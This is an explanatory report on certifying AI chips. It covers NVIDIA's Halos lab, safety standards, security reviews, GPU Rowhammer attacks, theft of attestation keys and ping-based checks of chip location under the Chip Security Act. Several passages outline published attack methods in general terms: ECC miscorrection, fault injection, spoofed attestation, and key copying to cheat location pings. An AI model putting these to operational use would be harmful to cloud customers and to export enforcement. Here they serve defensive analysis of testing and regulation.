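Outsiders can see the levels but can't easily check the conditions attached to them. NVIDIA shares its application note on using IGX safely only under a non-disclosure agreement. A robot maker can sign one, but an accident investigator or a researcher may not be able to. Public certificates would be more useful if they listed the main assumptions and the coverage achieved for each part of the chip.

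### NVIDIA's Halos inspection laboratory

A certified chip can still be used in a badly designed robot, so NVIDIA runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which checks whether other companies have integrated its chips and safety software correctly. In June 2026 the lab had 43 member companies, of which 16 worked on vehicles, 23 on robots and four on both. One member, Agility, is using the lab for its humanoid robot Digit.

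NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes the procedure. At the first meeting, the inspectors give the customer detailed checklists. They then carry out a series of audits and list the unresolved issues after each one. Finally, they issue a report and a certificate, which the customer takes to an outside certifier such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions. Six certifiers recognise the laboratory as part of their process. They can use NVIDIA's assessments of the chip and software, so they don't have to re-examine the whole platform for every robot.

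The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US accreditor, has accredited the laboratory since January 2025. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) runs until January 2, 2027, and classes the laboratory as a "Type C (second party) body". According to Accredia, Italy's national accreditor, such a body need not be separate from a parent company that designs or sells the products it inspects. It can also belong to a company that designs items similar to those it inspects (European Accreditation, 2022). The new edition of the inspection standard replaces Types A, B and C with "Type A" and "Type non-A" (ISO, 2026), so the label will no longer show whether an in-house inspection body is a separate unit.

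The laboratory reviews documents to check for conformity with NVIDIA's own safety manuals, which NVIDIA based on ISO 26262 and other standards. An inspector can find that a robot maker connected the error signal wrongly, but if the manual contains a mistake, a robot that follows it will still pass. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the result, since a failed inspection may delay a product that uses its chips. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, also sees a strategic motive. A robot maker that switched to another chip would lose the benefit of NVIDIA's earlier assessments.

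The arrangement is defensible because NVIDIA's engineers know the chips better than anyone else and can read documents that the company would not give to outsiders. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) argues that accreditation provides independent evidence of the laboratory's competence and impartiality. But accreditation doesn't make NVIDIA a third party. NVIDIA uses the label "Halos Certified" for products that pass, although this is a second-party inspection and not certification in the ISO/IEC sense. NVIDIA itself says that final certification is a separate assessment.

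The independence of certification therefore depends on how outside certifiers use the laboratory's reports. If they recheck a sample of the findings and test some finished robots, NVIDIA's inspection saves them work without replacing their judgement. If they mostly accept the reports, NVIDIA has in effect approved the use of its own chip. Certifiers could show which is happening by publishing how much they recheck and how often they disagree with NVIDIA.

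### When the chip works and the model is wrong

The hardware metrics count only hardware failures, so they don't measure whether the model running on the chip is accurate. A model can misclassify a cyclist as a road sign because of how it was trained, even when the chip performs every calculation correctly.

NVIDIA's design for loading trailers with automated forklifts shows how this could happen. A forklift's sensors often mistake the trailer walls for obstacles and stop it. Cameras in the warehouse therefore monitor the loading area, and an AI model checks the footage for people. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the model detects nobody in the area, the system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions. When a worker enters, the system turns them back on.

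The software that decides when to mute the onboard functions runs on the safety island, which protects it against many hardware faults. Another program checks for blocked cameras, dim lighting and other conditions unlike the training data, and restores the functions if it finds any. But if the model misses a worker in good light, the island receives no warning and the functions stay muted. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept, but the safety of a real installation depends on how often the model misses people there, and a chip certificate provides no evidence of that.

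ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, an area known as safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Engineers look for conditions that could trigger a wrong decision, such as low sun shining into a camera, and for ways drivers might foreseeably misuse the system. For known dangerous situations, they improve the design or restrict where the system may operate. They also use simulation and road tests to search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of.

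The standard has no universal target comparable to 10 FIT. The maker has to define an acceptable level of risk and show that the car meets it. This is harder than calculating a hardware failure rate, because no handbook lists how often a particular model will misread a road, and that rate changes with the weather, the country and each software update.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to the AI component itself. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements for the model, the choice and quality of training data, testing, and monitoring after release. The maker uses the evidence to argue that the model is safe enough. For a pedestrian detector, this evidence should show that the data include people of different shapes, in different clothing and light. Garcia (2024),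 in *Verifying and validating AI in safety-critical systems*, recommends such variety because models can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data.

Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 replaces ISO 26262. Before ISO/PAS 8800 came out, a Renesas engineer told Semiconductor Engineering that ISO 26262 still applied fully to chips that run AI, but not always to the AI software, because it was written for conventional, deterministic programs. A carmaker therefore needs evidence under all three. If it replaces the model but keeps the chip, the hardware analysis may remain valid, but it must produce much of the evidence about the model again. The Halos laboratory is also accredited for ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, but for these too its inspectors review documents and do not test how the car drives.

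## Testing a chip's security

A security evaluation starts by identifying what an attacker might want, because the failure rates used to certify a car chip don't predict deliberate attacks.

An AI accelerator has four main things to protect. Model weights must stay secret and unchanged, since altering a few numbers can ruin a model. User data, such as medical records, must not leak to the operator or to another customer on the same chip. Firmware can be public, but it must be protected from tampering, because anyone who can alter it may be able to switch off the chip's other protections. The identity key, which the chip uses to sign its attestation reports, must never leave the chip. Customers rely on these reports when they decide whether to send weights and data to a machine, so someone who steals the key may be able to forge reports and get customers to send them weights and data.

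### Requirements for accelerators: S.O.L.I.D.

In January 2026 the Open Compute Project, the industry group that recognised PUFrt's review, published version 1.0 of S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a list of security requirements for data-centre hardware. Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, its main document, asks makers to work with the list while they design a product, and not to treat it as a form to fill in afterwards. A companion page by Hummel (2026) sets out which rules apply to which devices. Accelerators have to meet the common rules for all products, plus those on system memory and on roots of trust. These matter most for AI chips:

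| Requirement | What the product must do | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum signatures | Check that firmware has a signature that even a quantum computer could not forge | Altered firmware |
| Rollback protection | Refuse to replace firmware with an older version | Return to a version with a known flaw |
| Measured boot | Have a root of trust record all firmware, settings and debugging modes, and report them on request | Hidden changes |
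| Memory encryption | Encrypt system memory | Reading data from the memory chips |
| Isolation | Stop users from seeing one another's data or making the device unusable for others | A hostile customer on the same chip |
| Hardened root of trust | Resist fault injection and side-channel analysis (working out secrets from power use or emissions) | Theft of keys by someone holding the chip |

The signature rule is meant to cover future attacks because chips stay in use for years. A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures that most devices check today. A maker can update most firmware, but not the code in read-only memory that checks the first signature. A chip built to accept only an older kind of signature will therefore probably remain vulnerable for as long as it is used.

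Hummel would also like customers to sign the firmware alongside the maker, with the chip checking both signatures. A cloud company could then block an update it had not examined, even if someone had stolen the maker's signing key.

Servers also need a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra. Microsoft, which announced Caliptra jointly with partners, describes it as an open-source root of trust that produces cryptographic proofs about a chip's hardware protections. Reviewers can read its design without the maker's help, which Gu and colleagues could not do with the H100's security processor. Reviewers would still have to check how the maker connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip. The rule covers an accelerator only if it is not enclosed in a server, so a separate cabinet of linked GPUs would need a dedicated root of trust, but a GPU card inside a server could comply without one.

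S.O.L.I.D. is weakest in its lack of numerical requirements for laboratory tests. It requires roots of trust to have protections against physical attack but doesn't set a minimum effort that they must withstand. The Chinese association standard at least sets a minimum number of attempts for such tests. S.O.L.I.D. also doesn't require error-correcting memory. It requires only encryption, which hides data from a thief but doesn't by itself reveal that someone has changed it.

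### The S.A.F.E. review

S.O.L.I.D. requires an outside laboratory to review a product's design and source code under S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which the Open Compute Project launched in 2023. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe the procedure in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, written for NCC Group, a security company that sells such reviews.

The review begins with a threat model, a description of who might attack the product and how. If the maker has one, the laboratory checks that it is complete and matches the current design. If the maker has none, the laboratory writes one. The maker supplies circuit diagrams, component data sheets and internal design documents, and makes its engineers available for questions.

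The threat model determines how far the review goes. In Scope 1, reviewers look for flaws that could compromise a single component. They read the firmware's source code, especially the parts that handle outside commands, and check how it uses cryptography. On a GPU, they might ask whether a malformed command from the driver could let an attacker take over the management processor.

Scope 2 adds the interactions between components. Reviewers look for places where one component trusts another without good reason. In one product, Kondziela and colleagues found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected environment, which allowed an attacker to use one to exploit the other. In an accelerator, the equivalent places are the handover from one start-up processor to the next and the connection between the GPU and its host.

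Scope 3 adds physical attacks, so the laboratory may probe the circuit board, inject faults, or measure information the chip leaks through its power use. In a recent review, Kondziela and colleagues quickly showed that fault injection could plausibly defeat the start-up checks of a device's main chip. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes using fault injection to undo factory limits on a card with the A100's silicon. Kate draws the design rule that blowing a fuse should only restrict a chip further, which a Scope 3 review could check.

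Scope 1 or 2 may be enough for a chip in a guarded hall that only the operator's own staff use. If the likely attacker owns the chip, as with chips that meter usage or are covered by a treaty, a review without Scope 3 leaves out the main threat. S.O.L.I.D. doesn't state which scope a review has to reach, although Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* notes that verifying the rule on hardened roots of trust requires Scope 3.

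At the end, the maker receives a detailed report with suggested repairs. The maker fixes what it can, and the laboratory tests the repairs. If the maker asks, the laboratory then writes a short public report for that combination of product and firmware.

### Why no chip fails

S.A.F.E. standardises how laboratories look for flaws but sets no pass mark. It leaves the verdict to the buyer, because the same flaw can be serious in one place and hardly matter in another. For example, a flaw that an attacker can exploit only by opening the server matters less to a bank with its own locked data centre than to a company that rents machines abroad. Hummel takes the same view in S.O.L.I.D., where a product may have known vulnerabilities and users decide case by case whether to accept them.

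The maker also controls publication. The laboratory releases nothing unless the maker explicitly asks, though a maker must publish the short report to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement. This control probably makes companies more willing to hand over their source code. But a maker can keep an embarrassing result private, so a buyer who finds no report can't tell whether the review went badly or never took place. The laboratory can refuse to write the short report if the maker withheld too much information.

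S.O.L.I.D. makes publishing the result mandatory, so a cloud company that writes S.O.L.I.D. into its purchase contracts can insist on seeing it. Reviewers can also check a product against the S.O.L.I.D. list. If the product misses a requirement, they explain whether it is secure anyway, according to Semiconductor Engineering, whose article promotes a review service. This explanation is close to a verdict, but the maker chooses the laboratory that gives it.

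The labelling is less careful than the procedure. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* promises makers a logo and "approved product" status once the laboratory has submitted its report, and a buyer could easily mistake that status for a passing result.

### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the maker writes down its product's security claims, a licensed laboratory tests them, and a national certification body decides whether to certify the product. Many types of product have a protection profile, a shared set of requirements that makes different products comparable. Laboratories evaluating smartcard chips also score each attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment it takes. A similar scale would give S.O.L.I.D. the measure of effort it lacks.

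FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and carry out encryption. The United States and Canada jointly run its validation programme. The standard has four levels. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, and the higher levels require the module to react to an intrusion, for example by erasing its keys. S.O.L.I.D. lets an expert decide whether a given product needs this validation.

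| | S.A.F.E. | Common Criteria | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A product with its firmware | The maker's security claims, often from a shared profile | A cryptographic module |
| Result | Findings without a verdict | Certificate or none | Validation at Level 1, 2, 3 or 4, or none |
| Who decides | The buyer | A national certification body | US and Canadian authorities |
| What the public sees | A short report, if the maker agrees | Usually the certificate and a report | An entry in a public list |

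A certificate that names an accelerator may therefore cover only part of it. A GPU's security processor could hold a FIPS validation even though the memory that stores the model weights is outside the validated module and no laboratory has examined that memory. PUFrt's S.A.F.E. review has the same limit. A buyer should ask which parts the laboratory tested, with which firmware, and whether the tests included physical attacks.

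### When one customer can change another's data

Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which very frequent access to one row of cells flips bits in neighbouring rows, including rows the program has no permission to access. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In July 2025, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such attack on a discrete GPU. The attack targeted the GDDR6 memory of NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

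Researchers attacking a GPU produced only eight bit flips, but in tests on five image-recognition models, a single flip reduced accuracy by between 56% and 80%. The flip changed the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, which can make the weight 65,536 times larger. The attacker needed no special rights, only the ability to run programs on a GPU shared with the victim. The attack broke the isolation between customers and corrupted the victim's weights, but it did not reveal them.

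NVIDIA advised customers to turn on the memory's error correction, which Lin and colleagues had assumed to be off. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists the products covered, which range from the older Volta generation to Blackwell and include data-centre chips. Some Hopper and Blackwell chips turn on a form of error correction automatically. On cards like the A6000, however, error correction can slow work by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with error correction off by default.

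Three follow-up attacks in the spring of 2026, *GPUBreach*, GDDRHammer and GeForge, went beyond spoiling a model and took control of the host computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GDDRHammer and GeForge work only if the host's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on, but error correction stopped all three attacks.

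In August 2026 the Toronto group defeated error correction too. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the number of flips on the same model of card:

| Attack | Published | Bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, error correction off | Does error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Yes |
| GeForge | Spring 2026 | 18 | Yes |
| GPUBreach | Spring 2026 | 45 | Yes |
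| GDDRHammer | Spring 2026 | 758 | Yes |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | No |

The bit-flip count rose about 7,000-fold in 13 months because the attackers improved. The count therefore depends on the tester's skill as well as the chip's resistance, and a low count may only mean that the tester used an old attack.

The A6000's error correction can repair one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. It can misread three wrong bits as a single error elsewhere, then change a fourth bit and record a successful repair. Lin and colleagues attacked four of the card's memory banks with error correction on, causing 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair and one that it silently made worse.

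Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The 94 errors work out at 23.5 per bank per day of attack, or one every 1.02 hours. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, the lost share of working time is:

0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

Lin and colleagues also gained control of the host. The silent error made this possible even with the IOMMU on. When it was off, some of the detected errors were enough, because programs could keep running for up to 10 milliseconds after the card detected that their data were corrupt.

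The GPUThor attack worked on all four models in one family of GDDR6 cards. It caused no bit flips on newer GDDR6 cards or on the cards with high-bandwidth memory that Lin and colleagues tested. The largest data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, so there is no evidence yet that the attack threatens them. The A100's error correction has the same difficulty with three wrong bits, but an attacker would first have to cause those errors in its memory.

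### What a memory test should have required

A laboratory could have tested isolation directly by running a hostile program beside a victim's and checking whether the victim's memory changed. The isolation rule in S.O.L.I.D. gives some basis for such a test because it requires that no user be able to make a GPU unusable for others, which is what GPUThor does. But for data, the rule covers only leaks, not changes. S.O.L.I.D. also requires the IOMMU to be on, which would have protected the host from GDDRHammer and GeForge but not from GPUBreach.

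To test error correction, the laboratory should check that it is on and also cause errors of one, two and three bits. It should require that no program can use data after the chip has found it corrupt. A chip that reports an error in time but acts on it 10 milliseconds late would fail.

The test also has to be long enough. Lin and colleagues saw one silent error in four bank-days of attack. At that rate, a laboratory that attacked one bank for a day would have a 22% chance of seeing an error (1 − e^(−0.25)), and would need about 12 bank-days for a 95% chance. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but it shows that an afternoon's test would prove little. Testing one card is also not enough to assess a whole family. With error correction off, the A5000 had more than three times as many flips per gigabyte as the A6000, and accounted for 306 of the 387 double flips on the four models.

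These tests are most useful before the chip goes on sale. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that a complete repair needs new hardware, such as stronger error correction or memory that counts how often each row is used. For existing cards, NVIDIA now recommends combining error correction with the IOMMU, watching the error counts and restricting untrusted programs. Lin and colleagues found that the counter for repaired errors largely stops after a few thousand, which limits how much watching the counts can reveal.

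OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, says in its warning about GPUThor that the flaw has no CVE number, the identifier that companies use to track vulnerabilities. A certifier who checks for "no known vulnerabilities" by searching for CVE numbers would miss it, so that search would not have replaced the test.

### When a valid report comes from the wrong machine

Confidential computing failed in a different way. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their attestation reports (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). They said that some of the keys came from fully updated machines in good standing (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker needs control of the operating system and a small device inside the server,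 which Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes as cheap and simple.

The GPU's security also depends on these keys. When a customer uses NVIDIA's confidential computing, the protected virtual machine on the host processor is the trust anchor for the GPU, according to SecurityWeek. With a stolen key, an attacker can present an unprotected host as a protected one. According to the news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the GPU's attestation report is also not tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker can show the customer a genuine report from one GPU while running the work elsewhere without protection. The attacker can do this without the GPU's own identity key, and the customer's weights and data are exposed even though every check has succeeded.

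A Scope 2 review could have found, on paper, that the report was not tied to the machine. A simple test would give a customer's checking program a valid report from the wrong GPU and require the program to reject it. To find the weakness in the host, the laboratory would have had to treat the whole server as the product, because a test of the GPU card alone leaves out the processor whose key the researchers stole.

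A product can meet S.O.L.I.D.'s memory encryption rule without being secure. The rule is meant to stop a physical attacker from extracting data, and it lists Intel's and AMD's encryption features as examples. The processors in the attack encrypted their memory, but Intel (2025) acknowledges that an observer could match some of the encrypted data to its contents. In Carnahan and Phelps's terms, the rule is a design standard where S.O.L.I.D. needs a performance standard, such as "an observer of the encrypted memory traffic cannot recover a key". S.O.L.I.D. also has a general rule on physical access, but it covers only the parts of a machine that people can reach in normal operation, which for a rack server means the front panel.

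Intel and AMD consider physical attacks such as memory bus interposition out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide a fix. Schneier on Security objects that confidential computing is supposed to withstand physical access. It is meant to hide data from the server's operator, who controls the operating system and can open the machine. Locks and guards keep outsiders away, but they don't protect the data from the operator who controls them.

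### Wrong, or only narrow?

If a certifier had declared in August 2025 that the A6000 withstands Rowhammer when error correction is on, the certificate would have been wrong from the day of issue, because the memory already had the weakness that GPUThor exploited a year later. The evidence for it was good, and The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes a notice in which NVIDIA drew the same conclusion from the GPUHammer study. A certificate stating that the card withstood certain named attacks for a stated number of hours would still be true, although it would not protect against GPUThor.

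The accuracy of a confidential computing certificate depends heavily on whether it excludes attackers with physical access. One that did would have been narrow, but theft of the host's keys would not contradict it. If the certificate promised to keep data hidden from the operator, it would have been wrong. It would also have been wrong, even if it excluded physical attacks, if it treated a GPU's report as proof of which machine was doing the customer's work, because the report never contained that proof.

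Certifiers can avoid false claims by making each claim narrower, but buyers then have to check more conditions themselves. The two providers in *GPUBreach* rented out A6000 cards with error correction off, so a certificate for the card with error correction on would not have applied. The main statement of a certificate should therefore include its conditions, in words that a customer can check against the machine on offer.

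Makers sometimes know about a flaw before certifiers do. Researchers told NVIDIA about GPUHammer on January 15, 2025, and about GPUThor on April 29, 2026, months before each attack was made public. In the months between, a laboratory could have certified the A6000 without knowing about an attack that NVIDIA already knew about. A certification scheme can prevent this by requiring makers to tell the certifier, in confidence, about every unpublished vulnerability they know of before it issues a certificate.

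## Checking where chips are

An export licence names the country a chip may go to, but the chip can change hands several times after it leaves the factory. Location verification is the governance function closest to becoming a legal requirement. In December 2026 the US Congress was considering such a requirement as part of the annual defence bill.

The demand for location checks comes from smuggling. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is a statistical estimate of undetected smuggling. In May 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence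 of diversion. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smuggling was happening.

Factories outside the United States make most of these chips, so American officers have few chances to intercept them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said that chip designers often sell through intermediaries, such as server makers, distributors and resellers. Each sale gives someone a chance to divert the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for diversion using trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers, but it has no routine way to check where a particular chip is.

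### How a ping limits the distance

GPS is a poor way to check where chips are because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading alternative is ping-based verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its identity key and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply took and checks the signature. Because the number is new, nobody can have recorded the right answer in advance.

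Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and no signal in the fibre can go faster. The message has to travel both ways, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay.

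A chip's owner can delay its reply to the server to make the chip look farther away than it is. The owner cannot make it look nearer, because the reply would have to arrive sooner than light allows. This helps with export control, because a smuggler would want a chip in China to appear close to a server in, say, Malaysia.

A slow reply proves very little on its own, since network congestion delays replies just as distance does. The server can send many pings and keep only the fastest reply. Every reply sets a valid upper limit on the chip's distance, and the fastest reply sets the lowest one. If an honest chip still looks too far away after hundreds of pings, the cause is probably a long cable route or a landmark in the wrong place.

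Landmarks have to be close to the chips. Singapore is almost 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest part of China, so a reply to a Singapore server in less than about 19 milliseconds rules out China. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. With several landmarks, the operator can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

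Faster links and signing time can both weaken the distance limit. Radio links and lasers between satellites carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a smuggler who used them could keep a chip up to 1,500 kilometres away and still return a reply in 10 milliseconds. A cautious operator would use the higher speed to calculate the limit. The chip also needs time to sign, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometres to the limit. The operator could subtract the usual signing time, but an attacker who found a way to sign faster could use the saved time to keep the chip farther away.

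### Why the identity key must stay in the chip

The ping measures the distance to whatever holds the key. If a smuggler copies a chip's identity key to a cheap computer near the landmark, that computer can answer every ping on time and with a valid signature while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

Without the key, a computer near the landmark does little to hide the chip's real location. It can forward each ping to the chip in China and pass the answer back, but the round trip will add a measurable delay.

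This danger is real, since attackers have stolen attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors. The keys came from host processors, not NVIDIA's GPUs, but a smuggler, like those attackers, has the chip in hand and plenty of time. A firmware flaw that let software read the key would be worse than a physical attack, because a smuggler could use it on every chip of the same type. Like a usage meter, a location function therefore needs a security test that treats the owner as the attacker.

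### The assessment by CSET

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise and two colleagues, compared ways to locate chips on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only pings and physical inspections met all four. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

| Method | What happens | Meets all four criteria? | An obvious way to cheat |
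|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site and identifies the chips | Yes | Move chips in before an announced visit |
| Ping | A landmark times a signed reply | Yes | Steal the identity key |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No | Bring chips back from elsewhere and post them |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No | Film another site or fake the labels |
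| Inventory tool | Software lists the owner's chips | No | Alter the software or its records |
| GPS | The chip or server reads satellite signals | No | Broadcast false signals |
| Network topology | An operator infers the place from the networks the chip connects to | No | Route the traffic through another country |

Engineers are also considering a check in which neighbouring machines repeatedly confirm that the others are still there. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, a smuggler would then have to move the whole group together. The method can detect that one server is missing without revealing where the group is. But it would miss the diversion of an entire cluster, which is what a large smuggling ring would want.

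*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". The software may well cost less than the other things a working system needs, which include secure landmarks in many countries, an up-to-date register of chips, and people to investigate chips that fail the check.

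CSET compared pings with inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. Pings also scale better, because the same landmark can check another thousand chips at little extra cost, while an inspector has to visit every new site. The simulations are good evidence on relative cost, but their results depend on how often smugglers would evade the pings, which nobody has measured in practice. CSET also wants inspectors to follow up leads from pings, because a ping can show that a chip is missing but not who took it.

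CSET expects location verification to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that "significant shortcomings" limit its value and have had too little attention. The system can't reach chips in an offline data centre. Chips already in China won't respond without new firmware, which their owners have no reason to install. The system also misses chips that go straight from the factory to a smuggler, unless someone has recorded that they exist and where they should be.

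CSET therefore proposes making one body responsible for knowing where every chip is meant to be, even after several resales. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CNAS (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, had suggested requiring exporters and owners to notify the bureau of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would supply some of the data.

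The landmarks and the servers that collect the results need an operator with no stake in the outcome, because whoever runs a landmark could falsify the timings. NVIDIA could run the servers, but it may lose a customer if it reports that a chip it sold was diverted. CSET recommends a third party certified by the bureau. In ISO/IEC terms, the bureau's approval would be closer to accreditation than to certification, because it would concern the operator's competence and impartiality.

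CSET advises regulators to let companies use any method that meets the four criteria during a trial period, then decide on a mandate. The trial would give the bureau results from real data centres before it sets a standard. But companies would have a reason to choose the method that is easiest to pass, so the bureau should test the methods itself during the trial.

### The Chip Security Act, from 2025 to the defence bill

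Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the bill as introduced would require high-performance chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These could include export certificates, regular location checks through a server, or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

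The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. A mechanism can now be software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site also qualify. The Secretary of Commerce chooses which mechanism to require, so a chip could comply without any new function if the Secretary decided audits were enough.

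Within a year of the act becoming law, the Secretary would have to require a mechanism for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. It would have to use techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, so the first requirement could not depend on hardware that does not yet exist. The duty does not seem to cover chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner.

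Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aim and claims no legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak in two places. Its one-year deadline is long given how fast AI is advancing, and the 2025 version had shorter deadlines. "Periodic" inspections could also follow a fixed schedule, which would let an owner move incriminating equipment out or borrow chips before the inspector arrives. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The bill doesn't rule these out, so the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations.

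Supporters tried to add the bill, which had not passed on its own, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed.

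Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported on December 9 that the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which Congress had not yet passed, now contains language from the Chip Security Act. The defence bill may not include all of the Act, so the March version is only a guide to what companies may have to do. The defence bill also takes language from two other chip bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

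### No kill switch, and what follows from that

Critics fear that a location function could develop into a way to disable chips remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

The clause the page quotes is weaker than this. Under the clause, nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The government therefore can't use this act to demand a kill switch, but a chipmaker could still add one by choice, or Congress could require one in another law.

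The exclusion also limits what location verification can achieve. A chip that fails the check or doesn't respond keeps running at full speed. The smuggler loses nothing until an investigator follows up the alarm, and by then the chip may be in a country where American investigators have no access. But a fault in the location system can't shut down a hospital's servers, and a foreign buyer doesn't have to worry that Washington will switch off a data centre. This is a sensible trade-off for a first version, because an unreliable alarm does much less harm than an unreliable off-switch.

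### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had privately disagreed. He described their reaction in technical talks as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

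*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on NVIDIA's H100. This is better evidence than a private remark, and the objection that the method may be infeasible now looks weak. The objection that it is untested is harder to dismiss, because a demonstration shows that a cooperative chip can answer a ping, but regulators need to know what happens when the chip's owner is trying to cheat.

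Supporters also stress the bill's flexibility. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, it prescribes no particular technology, allows audits for data centres without an internet connection, and has companies do the checking instead of the government. This addresses the industry's practical concerns but makes the law's effect uncertain, because a strict ping system and an occasional audit could both satisfy it.

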